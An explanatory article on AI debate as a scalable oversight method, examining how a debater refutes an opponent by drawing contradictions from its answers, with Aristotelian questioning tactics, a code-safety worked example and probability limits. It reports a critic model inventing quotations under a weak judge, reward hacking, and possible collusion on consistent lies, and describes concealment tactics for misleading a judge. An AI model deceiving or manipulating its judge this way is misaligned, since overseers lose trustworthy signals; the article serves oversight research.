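# Winning a debate by contradiction: how an attacker uses a defender's own answers against it, and where the method fails

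## What is AI debate, and why would a judge care about contradictions?

AI debate is a proposed method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a human or a weaker AI model that knows less about the subject than the debaters do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems on questions that their trainers cannot answer. Each debater has a reason to look for flaws in what the other says, so the judge may only have to settle a small point of disagreement.

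A debater can win such a debate by questioning its opponent, getting it to accept plausible premises, and showing that those premises contradict the claim it is defending. Why a judge might give weight to this depends on what the judge can check.

### The oversight problem

Much of the training of current AI models uses rewards. A person or another model grades an output, and training makes outputs like the highly graded ones more likely. This works as long as the grader can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can perform or judge them. People can pick up a block, so a robot can learn by copying them. They may not be able to control a robot's joints during a backflip, but they can see whether the robot has done one. For other tasks, a person cannot judge the answer even with an explanation, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle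 to notice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing quantitative social science research. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output directly. If the grader misses this selection, training rewards it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies the general pattern, called reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit systematic errors in its judge. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model.

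So the judge has to reward correct answers that it cannot check. Researchers call the search for a way to do this scalable oversight. People face the same difficulty with human experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI worked through the second half of 2019 on how a non-expert can get correct answers from experts. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the original paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

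### The debate game

In its simplest version the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

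The judge can simply be told to name the debater who said the most useful true thing. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her original answer.

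A debate of this kind follows one line of argument down to one disputed sub-claim, rather than listing all the considerations. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about counting primes. In a small version of it, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many of them lie below 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she has committed herself to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits that range in two, Bob points again, and eventually Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. The judge only had to add and subtract some small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one round. The argument assumes that Bob can tell which half contains the error.

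Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, generalises this. Suppose a fast checking algorithm H replaces the human judge. In a two-move debate about a question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x such that H(q, x, y) gives her the win for every reply y Bob could make. Longer debates add further layers of "there is a statement such that for every reply". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in the class PSPACE, which includes how to play a turn-limited game of Go perfectly. A judge who inspects single answers can only settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result but argues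 that learning should be at the centre of any study of scalable oversight.

The case for debate with real judges rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

### Two ways to beat a false claim

Bob won the prime-counting game because the judge could check a fact by dividing 91 by 7. He would also have won if Alice's counts for the two halves had not added up to 26. In that case the judge would have needed no facts about primes, only to remember what Alice had said. Li and colleagues' protocol includes both endings. Alice loses at once if her answers to the sub-questions do not yield her earlier answer. If they always do, and she passes a further test of how fragile her argument is, the debate narrows to one small claim, which the human judge checks.

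Refutation from facts is the more familiar of the two. *AI safety via debate* (2018) illustrates it with a game in which two people see a photograph and the judge does not. The honest debater says that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, cannot admit that the rectangle contains a cat's eye and says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow the dispute to a single pixel, which the honest debater may reveal to the judge to expose the lie. The pixel refutes the liar only because the liar made a claim as specific as "grass".

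This needs a fact that the judge can check. The same paper points out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

In a *refutation by contradiction*, the attacker takes statements that the defender has made or accepted and derives from them the denial of the defender's claim, or of something else the defender has said. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment. Alice claims that a proof of several thousand pages is wrong and names the lemma that contains its first mistake. Bob says the lemma is correct, and their dispute narrows to one inference in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Alice agrees that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but she denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has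 never heard of a functor can still see that her answers contradict each other and that she has lost. She can't escape by rejecting one earlier statement after another, because she said at the start where the *first* mistake was.

Contradictions are useful to a weak judge because it can often recognise that someone has answered both "yes" and "no" to the same question without knowing the subject. The judge also does not have to find out whether the premises are true, because the defender has already granted them. One contradiction can be enough, since in this form of debate a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments and need not answer the rest.

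The paper's small image experiment gives some support to the idea that making a liar commit to a claim helps the honest debater. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One honest and one lying debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels in total, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. A liar who has not named a digit can adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed. The debaters don't argue or answer questions, so the experiment provides evidence about committing to a claim in advance but little about contradictions in language.

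There are also reasons to doubt that contradictions will help a judge. *AI safety via debate* leaves open whether people are any good at checking inferences full of words they do not understand. It also mentions belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. If two debaters agree on premises that the judge thinks are false, a refutation built on those premises may fail to persuade the judge. Consistency also does not guarantee truth, because two debaters could collude to tell consistent lies.

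### The roles, and who can fill them

An everyday dispute can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A mechanic tells a customer that her car needs a new battery. She knows nothing about cars, so she has brought a friend who does, and he questions the mechanic while she listens. The mechanic answers that the battery measured 12.6 volts, that a battery with that reading is in good order, and that a battery in good order doesn't need replacing. The friend concludes from these answers that this battery doesn't need replacing.

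The customer is the judge. The mechanic is the *defender*, who upholds a claim and answers questions about it. His claim that the car needs a new battery is the *thesis*. The friend is the *attacker*, who questions the defender and tries to refute the thesis. Each of the mechanic's answers is a *commitment*, a statement the others can hold him to whether or not he believes it. The friend uses *premise elicitation*, asking questions to get the defender to commit to the premises the attacker needs. The customer can follow the result without understanding electricity.

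The mechanic could have prevented this by saying only "trust me." But suppose the customer had told him beforehand that she would take her car elsewhere if he refused to answer a plain question. His answers would then have been *required statements*, which a defender must give or else lose or face a penalty. The original debate game has no separate turns for questions, but it does have required statements. Each debater must open with an answer, and in the prime-counting version Alice must give a count whenever Bob picks a half.

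The customer cannot tell from what she has heard whether the mechanic was lying. If he wanted to sell her a battery she didn't need, her friend has caught him. But a car battery can show 12.6 volts at rest and still fail under the load of starting the engine. If that was the fault, the mechanic was right about the battery but careless in agreeing that a reading of 12.6 volts means it is in good order. An attacker who knew this could have chosen the question for that reason, and the customer would have heard the same contradiction.

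An honest attacker can use the technique against a dishonest defender, but a dishonest attacker can also use it against an honest one. The rules of the 2018 game let both debaters choose what to argue for, so neither is forced to lie, and the hope is that two well-trained debaters will both tell the truth. But a zero-sum reward gives a debater credit for any win, honest or not. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one player solves a problem and a critic attacks the solution. If the solver gets a share r of the judge's votes, the critic gets 1 − r, so the critic gains as much from discrediting a correct solution as a wrong one. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, which amounts to attributing to the defender commitments it never made.

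*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses different rules, under which the critic may agree with the solver and both can win. This should give the critic less incentive to attack a correct answer.

### Where the research stands in 2026

AI debate is an active research programme. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls it the leading protocol of its kind but proposes a rival, in which two AI consultants work together to find the source of their disagreement instead of arguing over it. The paper acknowledges that a fundamentally dishonest model is a similar problem for both protocols.

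Kenton and colleagues ran their training experiments at Google DeepMind, and one of its researchers co-wrote Li and colleagues' theoretical paper with researchers at UT Austin and UC Berkeley. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyses the game between superintelligent debaters. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists debate among the alignment methods it wants to fund. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out the assumptions and further research that would be needed to argue that a system trained through debate is safe. Irving, who led the 2018 paper, is a co-author.

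As of October 2026, no developer appears to have reported training a released model by debate. The closest work is by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They found less reward hacking with a critic than without one, and they call the result an early step. Li and colleagues use the term "debate-like" for large-scale training in mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues in 2025, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

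None of this training involves much questioning. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic writes one critique, of at most 150 words in the main runs. In the longer version, the solver then replies and the debate ends. Elasky and colleagues have both sides speak at the same time. Neither set-up gives the attacker a turn to question the defender and insist on an answer.

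## How does an attacker build a refutation from the defender's own answers?

An attacker that has a turn to ask questions still needs to know which ones to ask. It can find out by starting from the end. The attacker wants to reach the denial of the defender's thesis, so it looks for statements that together entail that denial, meaning that the denial could not be false if they were all true. Call the thesis t and its denial not-t. The procedure has six steps:

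1. Get the defender to state t.
2. Work backwards from not-t to premises p1, p2 and so on up to pn, which together entail it.
3. Decide how to word the questions and in what order to ask them.
4. Ask them, and obtain the defender's acceptance of each premise.
5. State the derivation of not-t from those answers.
6. Get the defender to accept that not-t follows.

This procedure is very old. Plato's dialogues show Socrates using it, and Aristotle wrote advice on it for both sides.

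### The Socratic elenchus

The philosopher Gregory Vlastos gave an influential analysis of Socrates' method in "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983). *Elenchus* is the Latin form of a Greek word that often means refutation. Vlastos defined the method as "a search for moral truth by adversary argument" (quoted in *Socratic philosophizing*, a 2020 survey of the scholarship). The answerer must assert the thesis as his own belief, and Socrates refutes it only if he deduces its negation from the answerer's other beliefs.

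In Plato's *Charmides*, for example, Charmides claims that sound-mindedness is restraint. The refutation has two premises:

- t: Sound-mindedness is restraint.
- p1: Sound-mindedness is always a fine thing.
- p2: Restraint is not always a fine thing.
- not-t: Sound-mindedness is not restraint.

Charmides asserts that sound-mindedness is the same thing as restraint (t), and Socrates gets him to agree to two premises, first p1 and then p2. If sound-mindedness and restraint were the same thing, whatever was true of one would be true of the other. But Charmides has agreed that something is true of only one of them, so he and Socrates conclude not-t.

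Working backwards to these premises is not hard. The thesis equates two things, so Socrates needs a feature that the first always has and the second sometimes lacks. Haslanger's notes for an MIT philosophy course, *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*, set out a similar argument from the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that piety is prosecuting wrongdoers. He then agrees that piety is the same in every pious action, and that other actions are pious too.

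Socrates usually offers no argument for his premises. Charmides could have escaped by answering that sound-mindedness is not always fine, or that restraint always is, and the refutation does not settle which of the three statements is false. According to *Socratic philosophizing*, Vlastos thought that Socrates' partners do not take their answers back because Socrates picks premises that are "so eminently reasonable in themselves", and so well entrenched in what the other person believes, that he runs no serious risk of losing those premises.

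This adds a condition to step 2. The attacker needs premises that entail not-t and that the defender would find awkward to refuse or take back. Most premises that entail not-t are useless because they don't meet this condition. For example, not-t entails itself, but no defender would grant it.

Socrates also usually insists on hearing what the other person really thinks, as Davidson points out in *Plato's Philosopher*. When Protagoras offers to let a point stand "if you wish", Socrates angrily refuses. A judge in AI debate has no direct way to tell whether a debater believes its answers. AI debate is closer to Aristotle's version of the game, because there the answerer can say whatever helps most and is held to it anyway.

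### Getting the inference accepted

Step 6 is needed even though a defender that has granted the premises seems to have lost already. Kapantais and Karamanolis explain why in *The Implicit Commitment to Truth in Dialectical Games*. In their model of Aristotle's game, the answerer begins with one commitment, the thesis, and can answer each question only with yes or no. If the question is "p?", a yes adds p to the answerer's commitments and a no adds the contradictory of p.

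A questioner can ask two kinds of question. A "naked" question asks whether p. A "sequitur" question asks the answerer to accept p because it follows from earlier answers. A questioner who asked only naked questions could never beat a sensible answerer, who could keep a list of past answers and say no whenever a question contradicted something on it. The questioner therefore needs sequitur questions to produce a contradiction. The answerer may say no to a sequitur question, but then has to argue that the conclusion does not follow.

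In this model, it makes no formal difference whether the conclusion follows. The answerer loses if the questioner persuades them to accept a bad inference. But if the answerer could always find a way to reject a good one, the questioner could never win, and Kapantais and Karamanolis conclude that nobody can seriously enter such a game without accepting that some conclusions follow from some premises. In AI debate, a judge can decide whether the conclusion follows when the defender won't concede, but this helps only if the judge can understand the inference.

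*Antilogic* (Castelnérac and Marion, 2013) reconstructs the rules of such debating games from Parmenides to Aristotle. The questioner draws the contradiction from a list of assertions and may not add any of his own to it, so every statement on the list comes from the answerer.

The program in *Elenchus* (2026) uses a language model to propose contradictions. A person develops a position in dialogue with the model, which records what the person has affirmed and denied. When some of these commitments seem to conflict, the model proposes a "tension", and the person accepts or contests it. The person's verdict determines which inferences go into the record. The model's role is to help the person reach a defensible position, and it has no stake in the outcome. An attacker in AI debate is trying to win, so it has a reason to propose contradictions that aren't there.

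### Aristotle's advice to the questioner

The eighth book of the *Topics* is largely about steps 3 and 4. Aristotle says a questioner must choose where to attack, arrange the questions in his own mind, and only then put them to the other person. Someone investigating alone can skip the arranging, and may even want premises as close as possible to the question. An opponent will refuse such premises because he foresees what follows from them. Most of Aristotle's tactics are ways to get around this refusal.

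One way to secure a premise is to ask for a more general one. Suppose the questioner needs the premise that the same knowledge covers both members of a pair of contraries, such as hot and cold. He should ask instead about opposites, a wider class that includes contraries. If the answerer agrees, the premise about contraries follows. If the answerer refuses, the questioner can still ask about a particular pair of contraries and generalize from there.

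The questioner can also ask for premises that support his premises. He should not draw the intermediate conclusions as he goes. He should also alternate between questions from different parts of the argument, since an answerer who hears related questions together can guess where they lead.

Small changes of wording also help the questioner get a premise granted. People hesitate to grant that an angry man desires vengeance for an apparent slight, because they can think of someone who is angry with his parents but doesn't want vengeance on them. They find it harder to object to a definition of anger as a desire for vengeance for an apparent slight. If they grant the definition, the claim about the angry man follows.

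The questioner is advised to leave it unclear which answer he wants, avoid insisting, and occasionally object to his own case so that he seems impartial. He should usually ask the most important question last. But he should ask it early with people who think they are clever at answering, because they say yes confidently at first and only start to quibble at the end.

Aristotle also recommends asking questions that the argument does not need. He compares this to drawing false geometrical figures, where the mass of detail hides the fallacy. The tactic therefore depends little on having a good argument, and it may help a dishonest attacker more than an honest one, who has no fallacy to hide.

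The questioner can also get the answerer to agree to several cases and then ask him to accept the general rule. If the answerer refuses, the questioner may demand a counterexample, though Aristotle thinks this is fair only once the questioner has given cases of his own. Aristotle calls an answerer ill-tempered if he refuses the rule without offering a counterexample or counter-argument.

When the answerer gives a real counterexample, the questioner can withdraw the disputed part of the claim and keep the rest. Aristotle's example is the claim that a man who has lost his knowledge of a thing has forgotten it. The answerer objects that the man may have lost his knowledge because the thing changed. The questioner then asks whether a man who has lost his knowledge of a thing *while it stays the same* has forgotten it. The objection no longer applies, and the weaker claim may be all the argument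 needs.

At the end, the questioner should state the conclusion as something that follows from the earlier answers, not ask whether it is true. If he asks and the answerer shakes his head, the audience will think the argument has failed. In a sequitur question, the questioner likewise asks about the conclusion only as a consequence of earlier answers. Aristotle also advises against deriving an absurdity from the thesis when a direct argument against it is available, because the answerer can deny that the result is absurd unless the absurdity is obvious.

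### When the answerer should refuse

Aristotle holds that a good argument goes from what is more plausible to what is less plausible, so the answerer should refuse a premise that is less plausible than the conclusion the questioner is trying to reach. "Plausible" here means accepted generally, by the answerer, or by the person whose view he is defending.

The conclusion is always the denial of the thesis, so the premises the answerer should grant under this rule depend on how plausible the thesis is. If the thesis is implausible, the conclusion is plausible, and the answerer may refuse any premise that is not more plausible still. If the thesis is plausible, the conclusion is implausible, so the answerer should grant everything that people generally accept, and even some things they generally reject, as long as they reject them less firmly than the conclusion.

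A defender that mainly wants to keep a true thesis would do better to follow a stricter rule and refuse any premise less plausible than the thesis it would overturn. Suppose the defender gives its thesis, t, a 90% chance of being true, and the attacker asks it to grant a premise to which it gives a 60% chance. It is certain of its other answers, and together with this premise they would entail not-t. Under Aristotle's rule, it should grant the premise, since not-t has only a 10% chance. Under the stricter rule, it should refuse, because the premise and the thesis can't both be true and the thesis has more support. Aristotle was writing for people who argue as training or to examine a view. He says that in a competition the answerer aims instead to appear unaffected by the questioner.

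Aristotle also suggests what the answerer should say along with his answer. If a premise is relevant and generally accepted, he should grant it but remark that it is too close to the thesis, which collapses if he grants it. If the premise is relevant but absurd, he should admit that the conclusion would follow from it but object that he can't accept it. Either remark shows that he foresees the refutation. An AI defender could do the same, so that its judge would know which premise the refutation depends on before the attacker completes it.

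### A worked example: is this code change safe?

Suppose two AI systems debate whether an online shop should release a change to its software. The change adds a function that takes the file name of an invoice and sends the file to the customer. The defender's thesis t is that the change is safe to deploy. The attacker has noticed that the function never checks the file name, so a customer who typed a name pointing to a different folder might receive a private file.

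The attacker works backwards from "this change is not safe to deploy" and finds three premises:

- p1: The function receives user input.
- p2: Functions that receive user input must validate it, which means checking that it is of a permitted kind before using it.
- p3: This function does not validate its input.

These entail that the function fails to do something it must do. They don't quite entail that the change is unsafe, because none of them mentions safety. The attacker needs one more:

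- p4: A change is not safe to deploy if it adds a function that leaves out a check it must make.

This is a *bridging premise*, an extra premise that two differently worded statements mean the same thing or are relevant to each other. Here it connects "must validate" with "safe to deploy".

If the attacker asked for p1 to p4 in that order and in those words, a competent defender would see the end by the second question. So the attacker rearranges them:

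1. It asks whether the function passes every file name it receives to the storage system, unchanged. The defender says yes, perhaps because this makes the code sound simple. A function that rejects nothing and alters nothing does not validate its input, so the attacker has p3 without having used the word "validate".
2. It asks whether the change records each request in a log. The defender says yes. The attacker has no use for the answer.
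3. It asks whether a login form must validate what people type into it, then whether a search box must, then a payment form. The defender says yes each time. The attacker asks whether every function that receives user input must validate it, and the defender again says yes. That is p2.
4. It asks whether a change is unsafe to deploy if it adds a function that leaves out a check it must make. The defender says yes, which is p4.
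5. It asks whether the file name comes from the customer. The defender says yes, which is p1.

The attacker now states the derivation. The function takes its input from the customer and passes it on unchecked. Functions that receive user input must validate it, and a change is not safe to deploy if it adds a function that lacks a required check. So this change is not safe to deploy. The attacker asks whether the defender denies that this follows. The defender has no grounds to deny it, because the inference is valid.

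The defender could have avoided the refutation by answering the third question, "Only if nothing has checked the input before it arrives." The three instances are reasonable, but the generalisation is too broad. If earlier code has already checked the file name, the function may not need to check it again.

The attacker would then follow Aristotle's advice and withdraw the disputed part. It would ask whether functions that receive *unchecked* user input must validate it, which the defender would find hard to deny. But the refutation now needs a fifth premise, that nothing checks the file name earlier. If something does, the defender says so and the refutation fails. Otherwise, the defender has to admit that nothing does or lie about code that the judge may be able to inspect.

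The qualification makes the result depend on whether the file name gets checked, which is what the judge should want to know. Without it, the defender loses either way, even if the change is safe.

### The cost of a long chain

Each extra premise is another chance for the defender to say no. If it accepts each premise with probability q, and the answers are independent of one another, it accepts all n premises with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.95 this gives:

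| Premises | Chance that the defender accepts them all |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

A defender that says yes 19 times out of 20 will accept all ten premises of a refutation about 60% of the time and block it the other 40%. The defender must also accept the inference, which makes eleven steps and, at the same rate, lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 57%. To get all ten premises accepted 90% of the time, the attacker would need premises that the defender accepts about 99% of the time.

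This limits how many of Aristotle's remote premises an attacker should use. Suppose the defender would accept p2 with probability 0.85 if asked directly. The attacker could instead ask for two remoter premises that together entail p2, each with a 0.95 chance of being accepted. It would get both about 90% of the time, so asking indirectly is better. With four such premises the figure falls to 81%, and the attacker should ask for p2 directly. Idle questions don't lower the chance of success, because the attacker doesn't need a particular answer to them, but they use up turns and the judge's attention. Aristotle says that reasoning consists of a small number of premises, and that anyone who keeps asking one thing for a long time is a bad inquirer.

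In the game that Kapantais and Karamanolis describe, the attacker can try as many different arguments as the fixed number of turns allows. If two separate ten-premise arguments each had a 60% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. This estimate seems optimistic because it assumes that the first attempt doesn't make the defender more careful in the second.

### A defender that sees the conclusion coming

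The independence assumption fails as soon as the defender works out the attacker's plan. A defender that accepts each premise with probability 0.95 before it suspects anything might accept each with probability 0.5 afterward. If it works out the plan with three of ten premises left, the chance that it accepts all ten falls from 60% to about 9%.

The defender only has to refuse one premise, and by refusing early it can choose which. In the code example, a defender that waits until the fifth question has to deny that customers supply the file name, which would look bad because it is a plain fact about the code. Refusing the generalisation in the third question is much easier to defend, because most generalisations have exceptions and the defender may be able to name one. Kapantais and Karamanolis consider the extreme case, where the players are ideal. The answerer starts with an inventory,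 "To Be Avoided", of every premise that could undermine its thesis, and says no to each of them when it comes up as a naked question.

A defender can have an honest reason to refuse early. If it is right about t, it knows that any valid argument for not-t must have at least one false premise, and it can look for that premise if it sees where the questions lead. For example, a defender that knew about an earlier check on file names would quickly find the fault in p2 if it saw what p2 was for. Hiding the plan makes the false premise harder to find, so the attacker is more likely to win against a defender that is right.

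Concealment also makes the judge's job harder. Aristotle counts it as a success if the questioner states the conclusion and people still ask, "Well, but why is that?" A judge in an AI debate who still asks that has no good reason to award the attacker the win. An attacker that hid its plan during the questions must therefore lay out the whole argument afterwards, leaving out the answers the argument doesn't need and including every intermediate conclusion.

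### Premises that nobody has stated

Laying out the whole argument is hard because people leave out premises that seem obvious. Malink (2015) argues in *The Beginnings of Formal Logic* that Aristotle set out to make every necessary premise explicit in the *Prior Analytics*, his later work on deduction, but not in the *Topics*.

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is an *enthymeme*. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines this formally. An explicit argument is a pair (P, c), where P is the set of stated premises and c is the conclusion. To reconstruct the argument, an annotator looks for a set of unstated elements, Δ, that together with P entails c. Δ can contain ordinary premises and also "if this, then that" conditionals, which allow the step to the conclusion. In the code example, if the attacker left out p4, P would be {p1,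 p2, p3}, c would be not-t, and p4 would be the missing conditional.

Entailment alone is too weak a test of Δ, because the conditional "if p1, p2 and p3, then not-t" closes any gap, whatever p1, p2 and p3 are. The resource therefore treats entailment as a mechanical check and uses argumentation schemes, which are catalogued patterns of everyday reasoning, to limit what an annotator may add. An attacker can also use only what the defender will accept, and a defender that rejects not-t is unlikely to accept a conditional that leads directly to it.

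Language models can propose the missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) asks DeepSeek v3.2 for one, two or three intermediate steps between a premise and a claim, then translates everything into propositional logic to test whether the claim follows. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses a similar method to show contradiction as well as entailment, which is closer to what an attacker needs. An attacker could use this method in step 2 to find out what to ask for, and in step 5 to check that the derivation has no gaps.

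Neither method requires an opponent to accept its premises. Extra steps may make an argument easier to check, but in a debate each one also gives the defender something else to refuse. Feng and Hunter also start from a pair of statements whose relationship is already known, whereas debaters may disagree about that relationship.

In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025), two models discussed which of two candidate premises an argument relied on. They were more accurate than a single model, but forcing them to defend assigned positions reduced their accuracy. An attacker in a debate always has an assigned position, so it may be worse than a neutral reader at telling which unstated premise the defender relies on. The experiment supplied the candidate premises, though, and an attacker has to find them itself.

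*LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating counter-arguments aimed at a speaker's premises, across 100 debate topics. Generating the counter-argument in one step worked better than using a pipeline of several steps, partly because the pipeline carried more invented details from one step to the next. The best method took account of both stated and unstated premises. The models wrote whole counter-arguments without asking questions, so the result is relevant to how an attacker might plan a refutation but does not show whether a defender would grant its premises.

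## What does a contradiction prove?

If the attacker in the code example succeeds completely, the judge learns that the thesis and the four premises can't all be true. In general, if a thesis t and premises p1 to pn are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

This is a weak result. Each of the five statements is either true or false, which allows 32 combinations, and the contradiction rules out only the one in which all five are true. The thesis is false in 16 of the other 31 and true in 15. To conclude that the thesis is false, a judge needs a reason to trust the premises more than the thesis, and the defender's agreement to the premises may not be a good enough reason.

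### The problem of the elenchus

Socrates sometimes claims more than this. In Plato's *Gorgias* he claims to have proved his own view true, although he has only shown that the other person's thesis conflicts with premises for which nobody gave a reason. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". He tried to solve it by attributing two assumptions to Socrates, which *Socratic philosophizing* sets out:

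- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, but by (B) his moral beliefs don't conflict. So all his moral beliefs are true. He believes the premises he uses, so they are true, and the thesis they contradict is false. He need not worry if the other person takes a premise back, because by (A) someone who defends a false moral thesis always has other true beliefs that Socrates could use against it. According to Vlastos, Socrates' evidence for both assumptions is his past experience of such arguments.

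Brickhouse and Smith object that this experience can't support (A), because past refutations showed only that people's beliefs were inconsistent, not which ones were true. They also point out that the true beliefs mentioned in (A) need not be moral ones, so a false moral belief might conflict only with a belief about some ordinary fact. Socrates' moral beliefs could then be consistent with one another and still include a false one. Polansky adds that Socrates also uses non-moral premises, which could be false even if his moral beliefs were true.

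Kraut thinks it would be arrogant of Socrates to believe (A), since Socrates has a finite stock of arguments and can't expect to find a new one every time somebody withdraws a premise. Kraut also denies that there is a problem to solve, because every argument has some premises that nobody has argued for, and we ask for a justification only when someone gives a good reason to doubt them. Vlastos conceded in reply that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for (A), and that Plato soon saw that justifying (A) from experience was hopeless.

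Kraut's answer works well for a reader of Plato, who can see that a premise such as "doing well and doing badly are opposites" is hard to deny. A judge in AI debate may know only that the defender granted a premise, not whether it is plausible, so the answer is less useful there. Santana suggests that the premises also deserve trust because both speakers accept them, while only one accepts the thesis. But an attacker that gains by winning will agree to any premise that helps it, so its agreement is poor evidence that the premise is true.

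On a more modest reading, the refutation discredits the person rather than the thesis. Benson argues that Socrates shows only that a person's beliefs conflict, and that the person therefore lacks the knowledge he claimed to have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* gives a similar account, in which someone with true knowledge would not have contradicted himself. *The Aristotelian elenchus* also describes an account of Aristotle's dialectic in which a refutation shows at most that an opponent's views are inconsistent.

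This is still useful to a judge who was about to take the defender's word for t. The customer has less reason to trust a mechanic who contradicts himself about her battery, but she has not learned that the battery is good.

### How many premises can a refutation afford?

A judge usually has some confidence in the premises but isn't certain of them. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defines the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. She explains that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

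She demonstrates the main step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The premises have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the chance that they are not both true is at most the sum, 0.3. The same reasoning works for more premises. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so its probability is at least the probability that they are all true.

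In a refutation the conclusion is not-t, and the uncertainty of not-t is just the probability of t. So if the judge doubts premise i to degree e_i:

P(t) ≤ e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n

If the judge gives each of five premises a 5% chance of being false, the refutation shows that t is at most 25% likely. With twenty such premises, those chances add up to 100%, so the refutation doesn't limit the probability of t.

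According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty can reach this limit when the premises are consistent with one another and the argument depends on every one of them. Suppose the judge is sure that exactly one of the twenty premises is false and thinks each is equally likely to be the false one. The judge is then 95% sure of each premise, and can accept that the refutation is valid while remaining certain of t. If the premises were true or false independently of one another, all twenty would be true 36% of the time, and t could be at most 64% likely.

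So extra premises can weaken a refutation even when the defender grants them all. An attacker that follows Aristotle's advice to ask for remote premises may get more of them accepted but prove less. If the thesis contradicts itself, the attacker needs no premises, so the sum is zero and t is certainly false. Forster argues that some of Socrates' refutations are of this kind.

Not every statement the defender grants adds to the doubt about the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an argument whose four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding these gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, which is nearly useless. But the conclusion doesn't need the fourth premise, and it needs only one of the two middle ones. A refined version of the theorem therefore ignores the fourth premise's uncertainty and halves that of each middle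 premise, which lowers the limit to 3/11. So an attacker does no harm by asking unnecessary questions, provided the judge can tell which answers the argument needs.

The e_i in the formula are the judge's doubts *after* learning of the contradiction, which may be greater than the doubts the judge had before. Suppose the judge began 90% sure of t and 95% sure of each of five premises, and treated all six statements as independent. The probability that all six are true is then 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that at least one is false. When the judge learns that at least one is false, the chance that t is false rises from 10% to 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The thesis is still about twice as likely to be true as false, and the judge's doubt about each premise has risen from 5% to about 16%.

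The table gives both figures for refutations of different lengths.

| Premises | Highest possible probability of t, if the judge still doubts each premise by 5% | Chance that t is false, if the judge began 90% sure of t and 95% sure of each premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 3 | 15% | 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 22% |
| 20 | no cap | 15% |

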